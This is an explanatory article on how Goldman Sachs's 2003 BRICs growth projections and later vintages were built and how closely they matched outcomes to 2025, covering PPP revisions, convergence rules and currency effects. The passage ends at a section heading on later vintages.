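# How well long-run growth projections for emerging economies aged, and what that says about AI growth forecasts

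## What is a long-run growth projection, and how can it be scored?

A long-run growth projection is a path for a country's output ten or more years ahead, which economists compute from stated assumptions about population, investment and productivity. Banks and international bodies publish these paths mainly to answer questions about relative size, such as which economies will be largest in 2050 and which will have overtaken others. The best-known set is *Dreaming With BRICs* (Wilson and Purushothaman 2003), from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. It projected that Brazil, Russia, India and China (the BRICs) could together become larger than the G6 (the US, Japan, Germany, the UK, France and Italy) in less than 40 years. More than 20 of those years have passed, enough to compare the path with what happened. Economists now project how much growth AI will bring, but almost all of those outcomes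 still lie ahead, so the older record can also help in judging the AI projections.

### Output, prices and currencies

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of all goods and services a country produces in a year. Nominal GDP values them at that year's prices. Real GDP holds prices fixed, so it changes only when the amount produced changes. Suppose an economy bakes 100 loaves at $1 each, and a year later 103 loaves at $1.05. Nominal GDP rises by about 8%, from $100 to $108.15, but real GDP rises by only 3%. In *Redefining Growth* (2026), the Indian government's Press Information Bureau put India's growth in the financial year 2025–26 at 7.6% in real terms and 8.6% in nominal terms, a difference that roughly equals the rise in prices.

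Small differences in real growth matter because they compound. An economy of 100 that grows 2% a year reaches 164 after 25 years. At 3% it reaches 209, which is 28% more, and after 50 years the gap is 63%. Compounding also makes it risky to assume that a boom will continue. As an example of a silly answer, Wilson and Purushothaman calculated that if China kept growing at its 8% a year, its economy, measured in dollars, would be 25 times larger than America's by 2050.

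Comparing countries requires converting their figures to a common currency, using either market exchange rates or purchasing power parity (PPP) rates. Market exchange rates are the rates at which currencies trade. *Global Growth Estimates Trimmed After PPP Revisions* (Elekdag and Lall, 2008) defines the PPP rate as the amount of a currency that buys the same basket of goods as one unit of a reference currency, usually the dollar. If a basket costs $10 in Chicago and 34 yuan in Wuhan, the PPP rate is 3.4 yuan to the dollar, even if the market exchange rate is different.

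The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP) can more than double the measured size of an economy. The Congressional Research Service's *How Large is China's Economy?* (2008) converts China's reported 2005 GDP of 18.4 trillion yuan into dollars both ways. The result is $2.2 trillion at the market rate of 8.2 yuan to the dollar, less than a fifth of US GDP, and $5.3 trillion at PPP, or 43% of US GDP. The PPP figure is higher because haircuts, rents and other things that are not traded across borders are cheaper in poor countries. PPP is the better guide to how much a country produces and how its people live, while market rates are the better guide to what it can buy abroad.

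As a country gets richer, its prices tend to move towards rich-country levels, and its currency appreciates in real terms, which means it rises in value after allowing for inflation at home and abroad. If a currency gains 2% against the dollar while home inflation is one percentage point higher than American inflation, the real appreciation is about 3%. Wilson and Purushothaman projected that about a third of the increase in the four BRIC countries' dollar GDP would come from rising currencies, so their dollar figures are a growth projection multiplied by a currency projection.

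### Where projected growth comes from

Economists usually split growth into the contributions of labour and capital (machines, buildings, roads), plus a remainder called total factor productivity, or TFP. Suppose the workforce grows 1% a year and the capital stock 4%, with a weight of two thirds on labour and one third on capital. Labour then contributes about 0.7 percentage points of growth and capital about 1.3. If output grows 5%, the remaining three points are TFP. In the 2003 Goldman Sachs model, TFP even includes gains from better schooling, because the model has no separate term for schooling.

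Labour is relatively easy to project because most of the workers of twenty years from now have already been born. TFP is much harder, and nearly all forecasters rely on convergence, the tendency of poorer countries to grow faster than richer ones and so close the income gap. Poorer countries can grow faster because capital earns more where it is scarce and copying a technique is easier than inventing it. The frontier economy, which has nobody to copy, is by convention the United States. *The Path to 2075* (Daly and Gedminas, 2022), the most recent full edition of Goldman Sachs's projections, estimates that over the previous two decades a country with half of US income per head grew about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than the rich economies near the US level. At that pace, the country would go from 50% of the US level to around 65% in ten years.

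But convergence is conditional. Daly and Gedminas note that before the late 1990s researchers mostly found it only among countries that shared certain features, such as working institutions, openness to trade and decent schooling. They think convergence has since spread because more countries have these features, and that the features still matter.

The edition of a projection published in a given year is called a vintage. Goldman Sachs's 2011 vintage projected that China would grow 3.5% a year in the 2030s, and its 2022 vintage projected 2.5%. Scoring a projection therefore requires knowing its vintage.

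### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is what its author expects to happen. A projection is what follows if the stated assumptions hold, and the author need not believe that they will. Scenarios are alternative projections with different assumptions, usually without probabilities attached. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, publishes scenarios. In its *Looking to 2060* (2012), the baseline assumed steady, moderate policy improvement, a variant assumed bolder reform, and both left out disorderly debt defaults and trade disruptions. In the OECD's *The Long View* (Guillemette and Turner, 2018), the baseline instead assumed that countries carry out no reforms, so the two baselines project different things.

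In practice, economists blur the distinction between projections and forecasts. Wilson and Purushothaman call the same numbers projections, forecasts and predictions. They warn of a "good chance" that outcomes will fall short of these numbers, but on the same page offer them as "a clear benchmark" for investors' expectations. Daly and Gedminas view their results "less as a forecast" than as a way to show broad trends.

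A growth projection can still be scored when it comes with a disclaimer that it assumes sound policy. Logically, a country with terrible policy does not refute the claim "If policy is sound, output will be X." But if policy was sound, the outcome tests the model, and if it wasn't, we can still judge whether it was sensible to base a headline number on that assumption. A company that planned around the number lost the same money whether the model or the assumption was wrong.

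The condition also has to be checkable without looking at growth. "Growth-supportive policy" is hard to check this way, because after a bad decade somebody can always find a bad policy to blame. Wilson and Purushothaman tested their method by running it forward from 1960, and attributed the shortfalls in India, Brazil and Argentina to policy that did not support growth. They may well be right, but they already knew the growth figures when they gave that explanation. Still, the bank has accepted the principle of scoring, since Daly and Gedminas compare their predecessors' 2011 growth rates with the outcomes, country by country.

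### The possible scores

The simplest score is the average growth rate, projected minus actual, in percentage points a year. It needs no exchange rate, so it tests only the growth model. The error in the level of GDP at the end of the period accumulates the growth errors and, if the figure is in dollars, also includes the currency error. Scoring GDP relative to the US adds any error in projected American growth. Newspapers report rank. For example, The Moscow Times' *BRICs halfway there* (2012) reported, from projections made in 2011, that Brazil would move from 7th place in 2010 to 4th in 2050 and Russia from 11th to 5th. Rank is a coarse measure because a large error can leave it unchanged when economies are far apart in size, while a very small error can change it when they are close.

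Judging whether the projection was worth making also requires comparing it with a simple rule that needs no model, such as "every country grows at the world average". The score is the projection's error divided by the rule's error, ignoring signs. A score below 1 means the projection was more accurate than the rule.

An invented country, Velmara, shows how much the scores can differ. It starts with a GDP of $1,000 billion, against $10,000 billion for the US. A bank projects that over the next 20 years Velmara's economy will grow 5% a year in real terms, its currency will appreciate 1.5% a year in real terms, and the US economy will grow 2% a year. Velmara actually grows 4.8% a year, its real exchange rate doesn't change, and the US grows 2.5% a year.

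| Score after 20 years | Projected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real growth | 5.0% | 4.8% | 0.2 points too high |
| Real GDP in home currency (start = 100) | 265 | 255 | 4% too high |
| Real GDP in dollars | $3,574 billion | $2,554 billion | 40% too high |
| GDP relative to the US | 24% | 16% | 8 points too high |
| World rank (12th at the start) | 8th | 8th | none |

The projected rank is right only because the currencies of Velmara's rivals also did worse than projected. Now suppose the world economy grew 3.5% a year. The simple rule then misses Velmara's growth by 1.3 percentage points, while the bank misses it by 0.2. For the size of Velmara's economy in dollars, the rule gives $1,990 billion, assuming an unchanged exchange rate. That is 22% too low, but still closer than the bank's figure.

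Scoring a projection also requires choosing which years to include and how to weight countries. Daly and Gedminas stop their comparison at 2019 to exclude the pandemic, since they expected countries to recoup most of the loss. That is defensible for judging a model of trend growth, but it is a more generous test than comparing the 2011 projections with what actually happened, pandemic included. They also weight countries by GDP at PPP, so China and India dominate the average, whereas an unweighted average counts Chile as much as China. Whatever the weights, there is a case for looking most closely at poorer countries. Liu and McKibbin, in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, find that published projections tend to agree about advanced economies and differ considerably about developing regions, so scores for developing regions are the ones that can separate good methods from bad.

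### When the statistics move

Scoring a projection means comparing it with the outcome, but statisticians keep revising their estimates of outcomes for years. The most dramatic revisions have come from the International Comparison Program, the worldwide price survey behind PPP rates, which the World Bank coordinates. China did not take part until the 2005 round. Before then, statisticians extrapolated its PPP rate from a 1986 comparison of Chinese and American prices.

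The new results, published in December 2007, put Chinese prices at 42% of US levels instead of 26%. When prices are higher, the same number of yuan buys fewer goods. According to the Congressional Research Service, this revision alone cut the estimate of China's 2005 GDP at PPP from $8.8 trillion to $5.3 trillion, or from 71% of US GDP to 43%. A month earlier, two forecasting firms, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Global Insight, had projected that China would pass the US by 2010. On the new figures, overtaking would have taken about 13 years from 2005 even if China grew 10% a year and the US 3%.

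The simple rule's forecast changed too. Elekdag and Lall report that the International Monetary Fund cut its estimate of 2007 world growth from 5.2% to 4.7% because China and India now counted for less in the world total.

The next round went the other way. The results for 2011, published in April 2014, put China at 87% of US GDP, as PRI's *All those stories you are reading about China's economy* (2014) reported, with part of the jump from 43% due to method rather than growth. (At market exchange rates the 2011 figure was 47%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Why News of China's Economy Surpassing the U.S.'s Should Be Met with Caution*.) Deaton and Aten, in *New price adjustments reshape world yet again*, trace much of the reversal to the way the 2005 round linked the world's regions. Eighteen countries had priced a common list of about 1,000 items, many of them tightly specified rich-country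 goods, such as a 2004 Bordeaux and a front-loading washing machine with a given spin speed. Such goods are rare and expensive in poor countries, so the list made those countries look more expensive than they were. Deaton and Aten tentatively put the overstatement for Asia and Africa at around 20%.

*Looking to 2060* appeared between the two rounds of price data and compared countries using 2005 PPPs. On that basis, it projected that China would pass the US within a few years. GlobalCapital's headline was *China to overtake US as top economy by 2016*. Anyone who checks that date against the later price data is using a different measure from the one the OECD had. In the most recent round, for 2021, China has 19% of world GDP, the US 15.5% and India 7.2% (OECD, 2024).

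Governments also revise their national accounts. In February 2026, India changed the base year of its accounts and overhauled many of its sources and methods. The Isaac Centre for Public Policy's *India National Accounts Revision* (2026) finds that this lowered nominal GDP for 2025–26 by about 3%, from 357 to 345 trillion rupees. Vallabh's newspaper column *Where did ₹6 lakh crore go?* (2026) reports that some commentators mistakenly compared one quarter's GDP in the new series with the year-earlier quarter in the old one, and announced nominal growth of 2.6%. Growth within the new series was 10.3%.

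A fair score therefore uses a single data series. It applies the old projection's growth rates to today's estimate of the starting year and compares the result with today's estimate of the end year. The next price survey should then have little effect on scores for growth rates, though it could still change scores for claims about rank and relative size at PPP.

### The main projections since 2001

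- **2001:** Jim O'Neill of Goldman Sachs coins "BRICs" in *Building Better Global Economic BRICs*, which looks only ten years ahead.
- **2003:** *Dreaming With BRICs* carries the four countries and the G6 to 2050.
- **2006 and 2011:** The accountancy firm PwC and then the bank HSBC begin rival series, both under the title *The World in 2050*.
- **2011:** Goldman Sachs updates its paths to 2050 and widens them to 70 economies.
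- **2012:** The OECD publishes *Looking to 2060*, for its 34 members and eight other large economies.
- **2013 to 2023:** The OECD issues further versions in 2013, 2014, 2018, 2021 and 2023.
- **2022:** Goldman Sachs extends its horizon to 2075 and its coverage to 104 countries.
- **2025:** The OECD (2025) goes to 139 countries and to 2100, with a revised method for productivity convergence and an allowance for climate damage.

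## How did the BRICs model get from 2003 to 2050?

The equations behind *Dreaming With BRICs* fit on one page of its appendix. The model applies them once for each year from 2005 to 2050. Each year's calculation starts from a country's workforce, capital stock and income relative to the US, and produces its output, its exchange rate and the starting point for the next year. Wilson and Purushothaman used the same equations for all four BRIC countries and changed only a few numbers between them. They left out recessions, booms and inflation, so the result is a trend.

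### Output, labour and capital

The rule that turns inputs into output is a standard one, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is real GDP, K the capital stock, L the workforce and A the level of TFP. The exponents are the one-third and two-thirds weights from the earlier growth example, and they equal capital's and labour's shares of national income.

For labour, Wilson and Purushothaman used the US Census Bureau's projections of the population aged 15 to 60 and assumed that a roughly constant share of those people would work. For capital, they assumed that 4% of the stock wears out each year and that each country invests a fixed share of its GDP: 19% in Brazil, 22% in India and 25% in Russia. The exception was China, where they assumed investment of 36% until 2010, then a decline to 30%. If a country's capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output and it invests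 25% of GDP, new investment adds 10% to the stock and wear removes 4%, so capital grows 6% that year.

### The catch-up rule

TFP does most of the work, and its growth comes from this formula:

TFP growth = 1.3% − 1.5% × ln(income per head ÷ US income per head)

The 1.3% is the assumed growth rate of TFP in the US. The logarithm is negative for any country poorer than the US, so the second term adds to the 1.3%, and it adds more when the income gap is larger. The 1.5% is the convergence speed, which Wilson and Purushothaman chose from the range of academic estimates.

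In a hypothetical country with 10% of US income per head, the logarithm is −2.3, the bonus is about 3.5 percentage points, and TFP grows 4.8% a year. At 50% of US income per head, the logarithm is −0.7 and TFP grows only 2.3% a year. The country would take a little over fifty years to get from 10% to 50% if capital kept pace with output.

With this built-in slowdown, China's economy ends up 1.26 times the size of America's in the model. The simple extrapolation that Wilson and Purushothaman warned against makes it 25 times the size. China's growth in the model falls to 2.9% a year by the late 2040s, partly because its workforce shrinks. As a precedent, they pointed to Japan, where growth fell from 10.4% a year in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1990s.

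India's projected growth rises from 5.7% in the early 2020s to 6.1% in the early 2030s, instead of slowing as expected, because of an assumption outside the formula. Wilson and Purushothaman gave India and Brazil a slower convergence speed at first, citing weaker education and infrastructure. They then raised it gradually from 2020 on the assumption that the two countries would be fixing these problems, so the baseline already includes successful reforms.

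The formula also prevents countries poorer than the US from falling further behind in TFP, because it gives them all a growth rate above the US rate of 1.3%. A country that has stagnated for thirty years gets a higher rate than it would if it had spent those years catching up.

The paper doesn't specify whether the formula compares incomes at market exchange rates or at PPP, but it probably uses PPP. At market rates, China's income per head was about 3% of the US level in 2005, which gives TFP growth of 6.4%. China's heavy investment would then raise total growth above 9% before counting any new workers, whereas the paper projects 7.9%. If the formula does use PPP, the 2007 price revision, which cut China's measured GDP at PPP by 40%, would have changed the growth projections too. The formula gives poorer countries faster TFP growth, so the revision would have added about 0.8 points a year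 to China's TFP growth at the start.

### From output to dollars

The exchange rate follows from labour productivity, which is output per worker:

Real appreciation = labour productivity growth − 2%

The 2% is the assumed growth of American labour productivity, so each percentage point of productivity growth above it raises the currency by one point. The reasoning is that productivity grows fastest in traded goods, which raises wages across the whole economy. Prices then rise for services such as haircuts and restaurant meals, where productivity has hardly changed.

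Poncet (2006) derived and used a similar one-for-one rule in *The Long Term Growth Prospects of the World Economy*, a rival set of projections from the French research centre CEPII. In her version, the currency rises by the productivity gap multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ, where γ is the share of traded goods in the economy. That multiplier equals one only if traded goods make up half of the economy, and it drops to two thirds if they make up 60%. She also measured the gap in TFP, which usually gives a smaller appreciation than labour productivity does.

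The table shows one year of the Goldman Sachs model for a country at each of the two invented income levels. Both countries have 1.2% more workers and 6% more capital than the year before.

| Growth in one year | Income at 10% of US | Income at 50% of US |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Contribution of capital | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Contribution of labour | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
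| Real GDP | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| Labour productivity | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Real appreciation | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| GDP in dollars | about 12% | about 7% |

The countries' TFP growth rates differ by 2.5 percentage points, but their dollar GDP growth rates differ by 5, because TFP growth raises both output and the value of the currency. Any error in the catch-up rule therefore also affects dollar GDP through both. China's output is projected to rise about sevenfold between 2005 and 2050, and its currency to about three and a half times its 2005 value, making its dollar GDP 26 times larger.

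The currency rule was also one of the first parts of the model to fail. According to *How the BRICs were baked* (2011), an article on that year's Goldman Sachs update, the bank cut its projection of the four countries' combined GDP in 2050 by $35 trillion, to more than $95 trillion, because it expected smaller currency gains. It did not lower its growth projections.

### A frontier that never changes speed

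The assumed American growth rate of 2% enters the calculation in several places. It is the threshold in the currency rule, and its TFP equivalent, 1.3%, is the starting point of the catch-up rule. Wilson and Purushothaman also applied the 2% rate to every G6 country, so their projections for France and Japan differ only because of population. They held the rate constant to 2050 and did not vary it in any of their published tests.

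The model also makes a strong assumption about how technology spreads. If TFP growth at the frontier rose by half a point, the formula would add the same half point in Brazil and India that year, and the relative sizes of economies would hardly change. Goldman Sachs's later ten-year growth forecasts depart from this assumption. *Goldman Sachs plan to raise 10-year growth forecasts* (investingLive, 2023) reported that in October 2023 the bank planned to raise them because of generative AI. By 2034 the increase would be 0.4 percentage points in the US, 0.2 to 0.4 in other rich economies, and only 0.1 to 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones.

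### How the authors tested it

Wilson and Purushothaman published several variations on their baseline.

| Change to the assumptions | Effect |
|---|---|
| China's convergence speed one third lower | Average growth over 50 years falls from 4.8% to 4.3%; dollar GDP in 2050 falls 39% |
| India's convergence speed as high as China's from the start | Growth in 2000–2030 rises from 5.8% to 7.4% |
| Brazil's convergence speed as high as China's from the start | Growth in 2000–2030 rises from 3.7% to 4.3% |
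| China's investment rate 5 points lower | Growth in 2000–2030 falls from 5.7% to 5.5% |
| Investment rates 5 points lower in all four countries | GDP in 2050 falls by about 13% on average |

Losing half a percentage point of annual growth for 50 years makes an economy only about 21% smaller. The rest of the 39% comes from the currency, which also ends up about 21% weaker (0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.62). Growth would fall further, but a China that converges more slowly stays poorer, so it gets a larger boost from catch-up in later decades.

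The convergence speed is therefore the most worrying number in the model, and it also has the least support. *How the BRICs were baked* makes the same criticism. By 2011 Goldman Sachs was using scores for growth conditions to help set the speeds, but China and Russia had been growing faster than their scores implied. The bank attributed the difference to a "secret sauce", which accounted for $10.2 trillion of China's projected GDP in 2050.

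Wilson and Purushothaman checked their projections against a published regression by the economists Ross Levine and David Renelt, which predicts growth over thirty years from initial income, investment, population growth and schooling. The regression gave growth of 5.8% a year for China (their own model gave 5.6%), 5.3% for India (5.8%), 3.5% for Russia (3.9%) and 3.3% for Brazil (3.7%). The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both methods assume that poor countries catch up if they invest enough.

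To test the model against history, Wilson and Purushothaman started it in 1960 for 11 countries and compared its average growth rates with actual growth up to 2000. They had no population projections from 1960, so they used actual population figures, which amounts to a perfect forecast of labour. The errors were small for the US, the UK, Germany, France and Italy. The model overpredicted growth in India, Brazil and Argentina, and underpredicted it in the fast-growing Asian economies, in some by a wide margin.

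Wilson and Purushothaman found these results "generally encouraging". But the model did best for countries that were already fairly rich, where there was less catching up to predict. India and Brazil were the only BRIC countries in the sample, and both fell short. The test covered only growth, so it offers no support for the currency rule. *How Solid are the BRICs?* (O'Neill, Wilson and colleagues, 2005) summed up the same exercise more favourably, saying that the model would have accurately predicted growth in the developed economies and some key Asian ones. It did not mention the underprediction.

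### The condition attached

All of the projections assume that the four countries maintain policies and develop institutions that support growth. Wilson and Purushothaman list stable prices and public finances, stable political institutions, openness to trade and foreign investment, and good education. They don't include these conditions as variables in the equations, but suggest thinking of them as acting through the investment rate and the convergence speed. A decade of bad government would therefore lower one or both in the model. The baseline assumes no such decade, and the paper gives no probability of one.

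The model projected that Brazil would grow about 4% a year from 2005, up from 2.9% a year over the previous decade. "Dreaming with BRICs" warned that even the reduced convergence speed it assumed for Brazil might prove too optimistic without deeper reform, but kept that speed in the baseline.

The 2003 and 2005 papers differ on how much had to go right for the BRICs to follow the projected path. The 2003 paper said they needed broadly favourable conditions but not "miracle" performance. In 2005 O'Neill and colleagues described the same projections as what could happen "if everything went right". This affects how the projections should be scored. If ordinary good policy is enough, the path is something like a central estimate for a well-run country, and outcomes should land on both sides of it. But if everything has to go right, the path is close to an upper limit, and nearly every country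 should fall short.

### A different catch-up rule

Poncet used the same production function as Goldman Sachs and the same one-third share for capital, so her projections show how much depends on the catch-up rule. She called Goldman Sachs's assumption of systematic catch-up ad hoc and unrealistic. She plotted countries' TFP relative to the US in 1980 against their TFP growth over the next 25 years, and the line was almost flat. Only 16 of 100 countries had gained on the US.

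She replaced the rule with one she estimated from data on 105 countries over 1965–2005. In her rule, TFP growth depends on years of schooling, the country's distance from the frontier, and a fixed term for each world region. China's economy then reaches $31 trillion in 2050 and stays behind the US, which reaches $38 trillion. Brazil's TFP barely grows, its currency falls, and its dollar GDP in 2050 is about a tenth of the Goldman Sachs figure.

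Poncet's criticism of the 2003 rule is fair, but her own rule relies too heavily on the recent past. Its regional term subtracts 0.4 percentage points a year from TFP growth in South America and adds 1.8 points in the region that includes China, and she carries both forward from 1985–2005 to 2050. Brazil stagnates for 45 years in her projection largely because South America did badly in those two decades. Much of her data also predates the spread of convergence in the late 1990s. The two models differ mainly in how much weight they give a country's recent record, which Wilson and Purushothaman leave out of their formula and Poncet largely projects forward.

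### What changed in 2022

Daly and Gedminas kept the production function and chose an approach to catch-up between these two. They fitted the general convergence term, which depends only on income relative to the US, to the previous 40 years of cross-country data, and got slower convergence than in the earlier projections. They also dropped the scores for growth conditions, which had predicted later productivity poorly, and added a term they call momentum. It raises the projection for a country whose productivity has recently grown faster than its income level would suggest, and lowers it for one whose productivity has lagged.

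Momentum fades with a half-life of five years. If it initially adds 2 points to a country's TFP growth, it adds 1 point after five years, half a point after ten, and almost nothing after twenty. Over the whole period, this leaves productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. Among the largest economies, India and China began with the most positive momentum, and Brazil and South Africa with the most negative. As that negative momentum fades, South Africa's projected growth rises from 2.8% a year in 2024–29 to 3.6% in the 2030s, and Brazil's from 2.4% to 2.8%. These increases don't depend on any particular reform, because the fading is built into the model.

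Daly and Gedminas also weakened the link between ageing and employment. The earlier versions tied the workforce directly to the number of people of working age. But from 2000 to 2019, when the working-age share of the population fell by one percentage point, the share of people employed typically fell by only 0.25 points, mainly because people retired later. Suppose 65% of a country's people are of working age and 45% have jobs, and the working-age share then drops to 61%. If the total population doesn't change, the workforce shrinks by 6% under the old rule and by about 2% under the new one. The change raises projected growth in ageing countries such as China, so the cuts to China's projection would have been deeper without it.

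It is less clear whether the relationship will last. Daly and Gedminas note that much of the change came from fewer people retiring early, which cannot continue indefinitely. In *2075年への道筋*, the Japanese edition of a follow-up paper, Daly, Njie and Allen (2025) see no sign that the trend towards longer working lives is fading, and add that it has appeared even in countries that barely changed their pension systems.

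Other changes were smaller. Daly and Gedminas still linked a country's investment rate to its share of children and old people, as in the previous vintage, but re-estimated the strength of the link. In their model, currency movements depend on productivity and on how far a currency starts from its normal level for the country's income. They chose not to model education separately because, in their experience, breaking down the inputs more finely had not improved forecasts.

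The combined effect shows in the growth rates that successive vintages give for the 2030s.

| Projected real growth a year, 2030–39 | 2003 vintage | 2011 vintage | 2022 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| India | 6.1% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Brazil | 3.9% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Russia | 2.9% | 2.8% | 1.6% |

These numbers had changed very little by 2011, despite eight years of new data, but by 2022 each had fallen by at least one point.

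Forecasters outside Goldman Sachs still use the basic method. In November 2026 the think tank BRICS+ Thinking published new projections, co-authored by Jim O'Neill. They show emerging economies passing half of world output by 2034 and reaching 53% in 2050, up from 39% now, according to The Straits Times' *Emerging markets will overtake developed economies by 2034, report says* (2026). A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *2034年，全球经济格局或将迎来历史性逆转* (2026), lists the long-run factors as population, investment, productivity and currencies that keep appreciating as countries get richer. The new projections put India's economy at $19.5 trillion in 2050, compared with $22.2 trillion in Goldman Sachs's 2022 projections, both in 2021 dollars.

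## How close did the BRICs projections come?

In 2003 Wilson and Purushothaman projected that by 2025 the four BRIC economies would together be 53% as large as the G6, measured in dollars. The actual figure was 57%, which is very close for a projection that started from 13% and covered 22 years. The projections for individual countries were much less accurate, and so were the growth and currency projections behind them.

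The table compares the projections with International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates of GDP in 2025 at market exchange rates. The last column divides each projection's error by the error from simply assuming that the country's GDP would keep its 2003 ratio to US GDP.

| GDP in 2025 | Projected in 2003 | Outcome | Outcome against projection | Error ÷ simple rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, % of US | 55.7 | 63.8 | 15% larger | 0.16 |
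| India, % of US | 17.3 | 12.7 | 26% smaller | 0.57 |
| Russia, % of US | 12.3 | 8.3 | 32% smaller | 0.91 |
| Brazil, % of US | 9.2 | 7.5 | 18% smaller | 0.52 |
| All four, % of US | 94.6 | 92.4 | 2% smaller | 0.03 |
| All four, % of G6 | 53.1 | 56.7 | 7% larger | 0.08 |

The projected total was about right only because the errors mostly cancelled. China's economy ended up larger than projected by about 8% of US GDP, while those of Brazil, Russia and India together ended up smaller by about 10% of US GDP. A company that had planned for four big new markets would have found those three, taken together, about a quarter smaller than projected.

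The BRICs were also larger relative to the G6 because Japan's economy was smaller than projected. Wilson and Purushothaman projected that it would be 30% of the size of America's in 2025, but it was 14%. If Japan had met its projection, the BRICs' combined economy would have been 52% of the size of the G6's instead of 57%. This is why the four countries fell slightly short of the projection relative to the US but exceeded it relative to the G6.

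Still, the projection beat the simple rule for all four countries, though only by a small margin for Russia. For Brazil, the result depends heavily on the starting year, because the Brazilian currency had collapsed shortly before 2003. In the paper's figures, Brazil's GDP fell from 7.8% of America's in 2000 (6.4% in current data) to 4.2% in 2003. By 2025 it was 7.5%. Assuming in 2000 that Brazil's relative size would never change would have been more accurate than using the model.

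### The path to 2025

The BRICs reached the projected total by a very different path from the one in the paper. At first they were far ahead of the projections. O'Neill and colleagues reported in 2005 that each of the four had beaten its projected growth for 2004 by at least a percentage point, and concluded that the "dream" could come true sooner than they had thought.

By 2010 the BRICs were far ahead of the 2003 projections. *The BRICs Remain in the Fast Lane* (Wilson, Burgi and Carlson, 2011) put their combined GDP at over 75% of America's. The 2003 projections had it at 41% that year and didn't have it reaching 75% until 2020. China passed Japan in 2010, about five years earlier than projected. The BRICs had also contributed more than half of the growth in world output, measured in dollars, over the previous three years. This comfortably met another 2003 projection, that the BRICs would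 be adding more spending each year than the G6 by 2009.

The BRICs' combined GDP rose only from a little over 75% of America's in 2010 to 92% in 2025. Judged in 2010, the paper would have seemed much too cautious, and Wilson and colleagues concluded roughly that. They expected the group's recent advances to have "staying power" and thought it would overtake the US within a few years.

Brazil is the clearest example. The 2003 paper projected that Brazil's economy would pass Italy's in 2025, and the bank's 2008 update still put that about ten years away. Brazil passed Italy in 2010, 15 years earlier than first projected, but by 2025 its economy was smaller than Italy's again.

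Most of this doesn't show up in the rankings. None of the ten countries in the 2003 paper was more than two places from its projected rank in 2025. India's economy was well below its projected size, but it was 88% as large as Japan's, compared with a projected 57%.

### Growth, five years at a time

The projected growth rates below are averages of the yearly figures in the 2003 paper. The actual rates are averages of official figures, rounded to the nearest half a percentage point because statisticians keep revising those figures.

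| Average real growth a year | 2005–09 | 2010–14 | 2015–19 | 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, projected | 7.4% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| China, outcome | 11.5% | 8.5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| India, projected | 6.1% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| India, outcome | 8% | 7% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Russia, projected | 4.9% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Russia, outcome | 4% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Brazil, projected | 4.1% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
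| Brazil, outcome | 3.5% | 3.5% | −0.5% | 2% |

China grew faster than projected in every period, but by a smaller margin each time. The model correctly projected a steady slowdown but started it from far too low a growth rate. By the early 2020s, growth had slowed to roughly the projected rate, though output was still well above the projected level because of the faster growth in earlier years.

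India also beat its projection until the pandemic. Russia and Brazil fell short in all four periods. In the first period the shortfalls were small, and Russia's came entirely from 2009, when its economy shrank by almost 8%. The large ones came in 2015–19, after political and economic shocks in both countries.

The model mostly ranked the four countries in the right order but misjudged how much their growth rates would differ. Wilson and Purushothaman projected that growth in China and Brazil would differ by only one or two percentage points for most of the 2010s, but the actual gap was more than six points.

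### Growth or exchange rates?

The next table splits the dollar projections for China and Brazil into the starting figure, real growth and the exchange rate. The outcomes come from current official data, adjusted for US inflation since 2003.

| | China, projected | China, outcome | Brazil, projected | Brazil, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2003, billions of dollars | 1,353 | about 1,670 | 461 | about 560 |
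| Real GDP in 2025 (2003 = 1) | 3.47 | 5.3 | 2.33 | 1.65 |
| Real value of the currency in 2025 (2003 = 1) | 2.18 | 1.33 | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| GDP in 2025, billions of 2003 dollars | 10,213 | about 11,700 | 1,695 | about 1,380 |

For China, two large errors nearly cancelled out. Real GDP ended up about 50% higher than projected, and the currency about 40% lower. The rest of the difference between projected and actual dollar GDP comes from the starting figure, which is about 23% higher in current data, partly because a 2004 business census found a lot of services that statisticians had missed.

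This result fits the model poorly, because under its currency rule the two errors should go in the same direction. China's productivity grew much faster than projected, but its currency appreciated much less. By 2014 the yuan had gained about 75% in real terms, but it has since lost more than half of that gain. Wilson and Purushothaman had suggested that the yuan could double in ten years if China let it float freely, which China didn't do. That partly excuses the rule, although a forecaster in 2003 also had to judge whether China would float its currency.

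In Brazil nearly all of the error was in growth. Real GDP in 2025 was about 30% below the projection, while the currency was only about 5% below. The small currency error probably isn't evidence that the currency rule worked, because Brazilian productivity grew far too slowly to produce a 50% real appreciation under the rule. The simpler explanation is that the currency was unusually cheap in 2003 and recovered.

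If the projected growth and currency appreciation are applied to today's estimates of 2003 GDP, China would have reached 65% of US GDP in 2025 and Brazil 10.6%. They actually reached 64% and 7.5%. Correcting the starting data therefore makes the projection for Brazil look considerably worse and the one for China almost perfect, although the close match for China was still lucky.

India's shortfall in dollars also came from an error in the currency projection. Its economy grew faster than projected over the two decades, but the rupee didn't rise nearly as much as the exchange-rate rule implied.

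The same thing happened across emerging economies. According to Daly and Gedminas, the combined GDP of these economies grew 5.7% a year in real terms in 2000–09 and 8.9% a year in inflation-adjusted dollars. The difference, about three points a year, is roughly the real appreciation of their currencies. In 2010–19 the two figures were 5.1% and 5.0%, so on average there was no appreciation. The 2003 paper had projected real appreciation of about 2.5% a year for the BRICs over fifty years. That was a little below the emerging-economy average in the first decade and well above it in the second.

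At PPP, which leaves out these currency swings, the four countries' combined GDP was already more than 20% larger than the G6's in 2025. This shows how much of the remaining dollar gap with the G6 comes from prices and exchange rates, but it doesn't make the 2003 projection a success, because that projection was explicitly in dollars.

### Did the later vintages do better?

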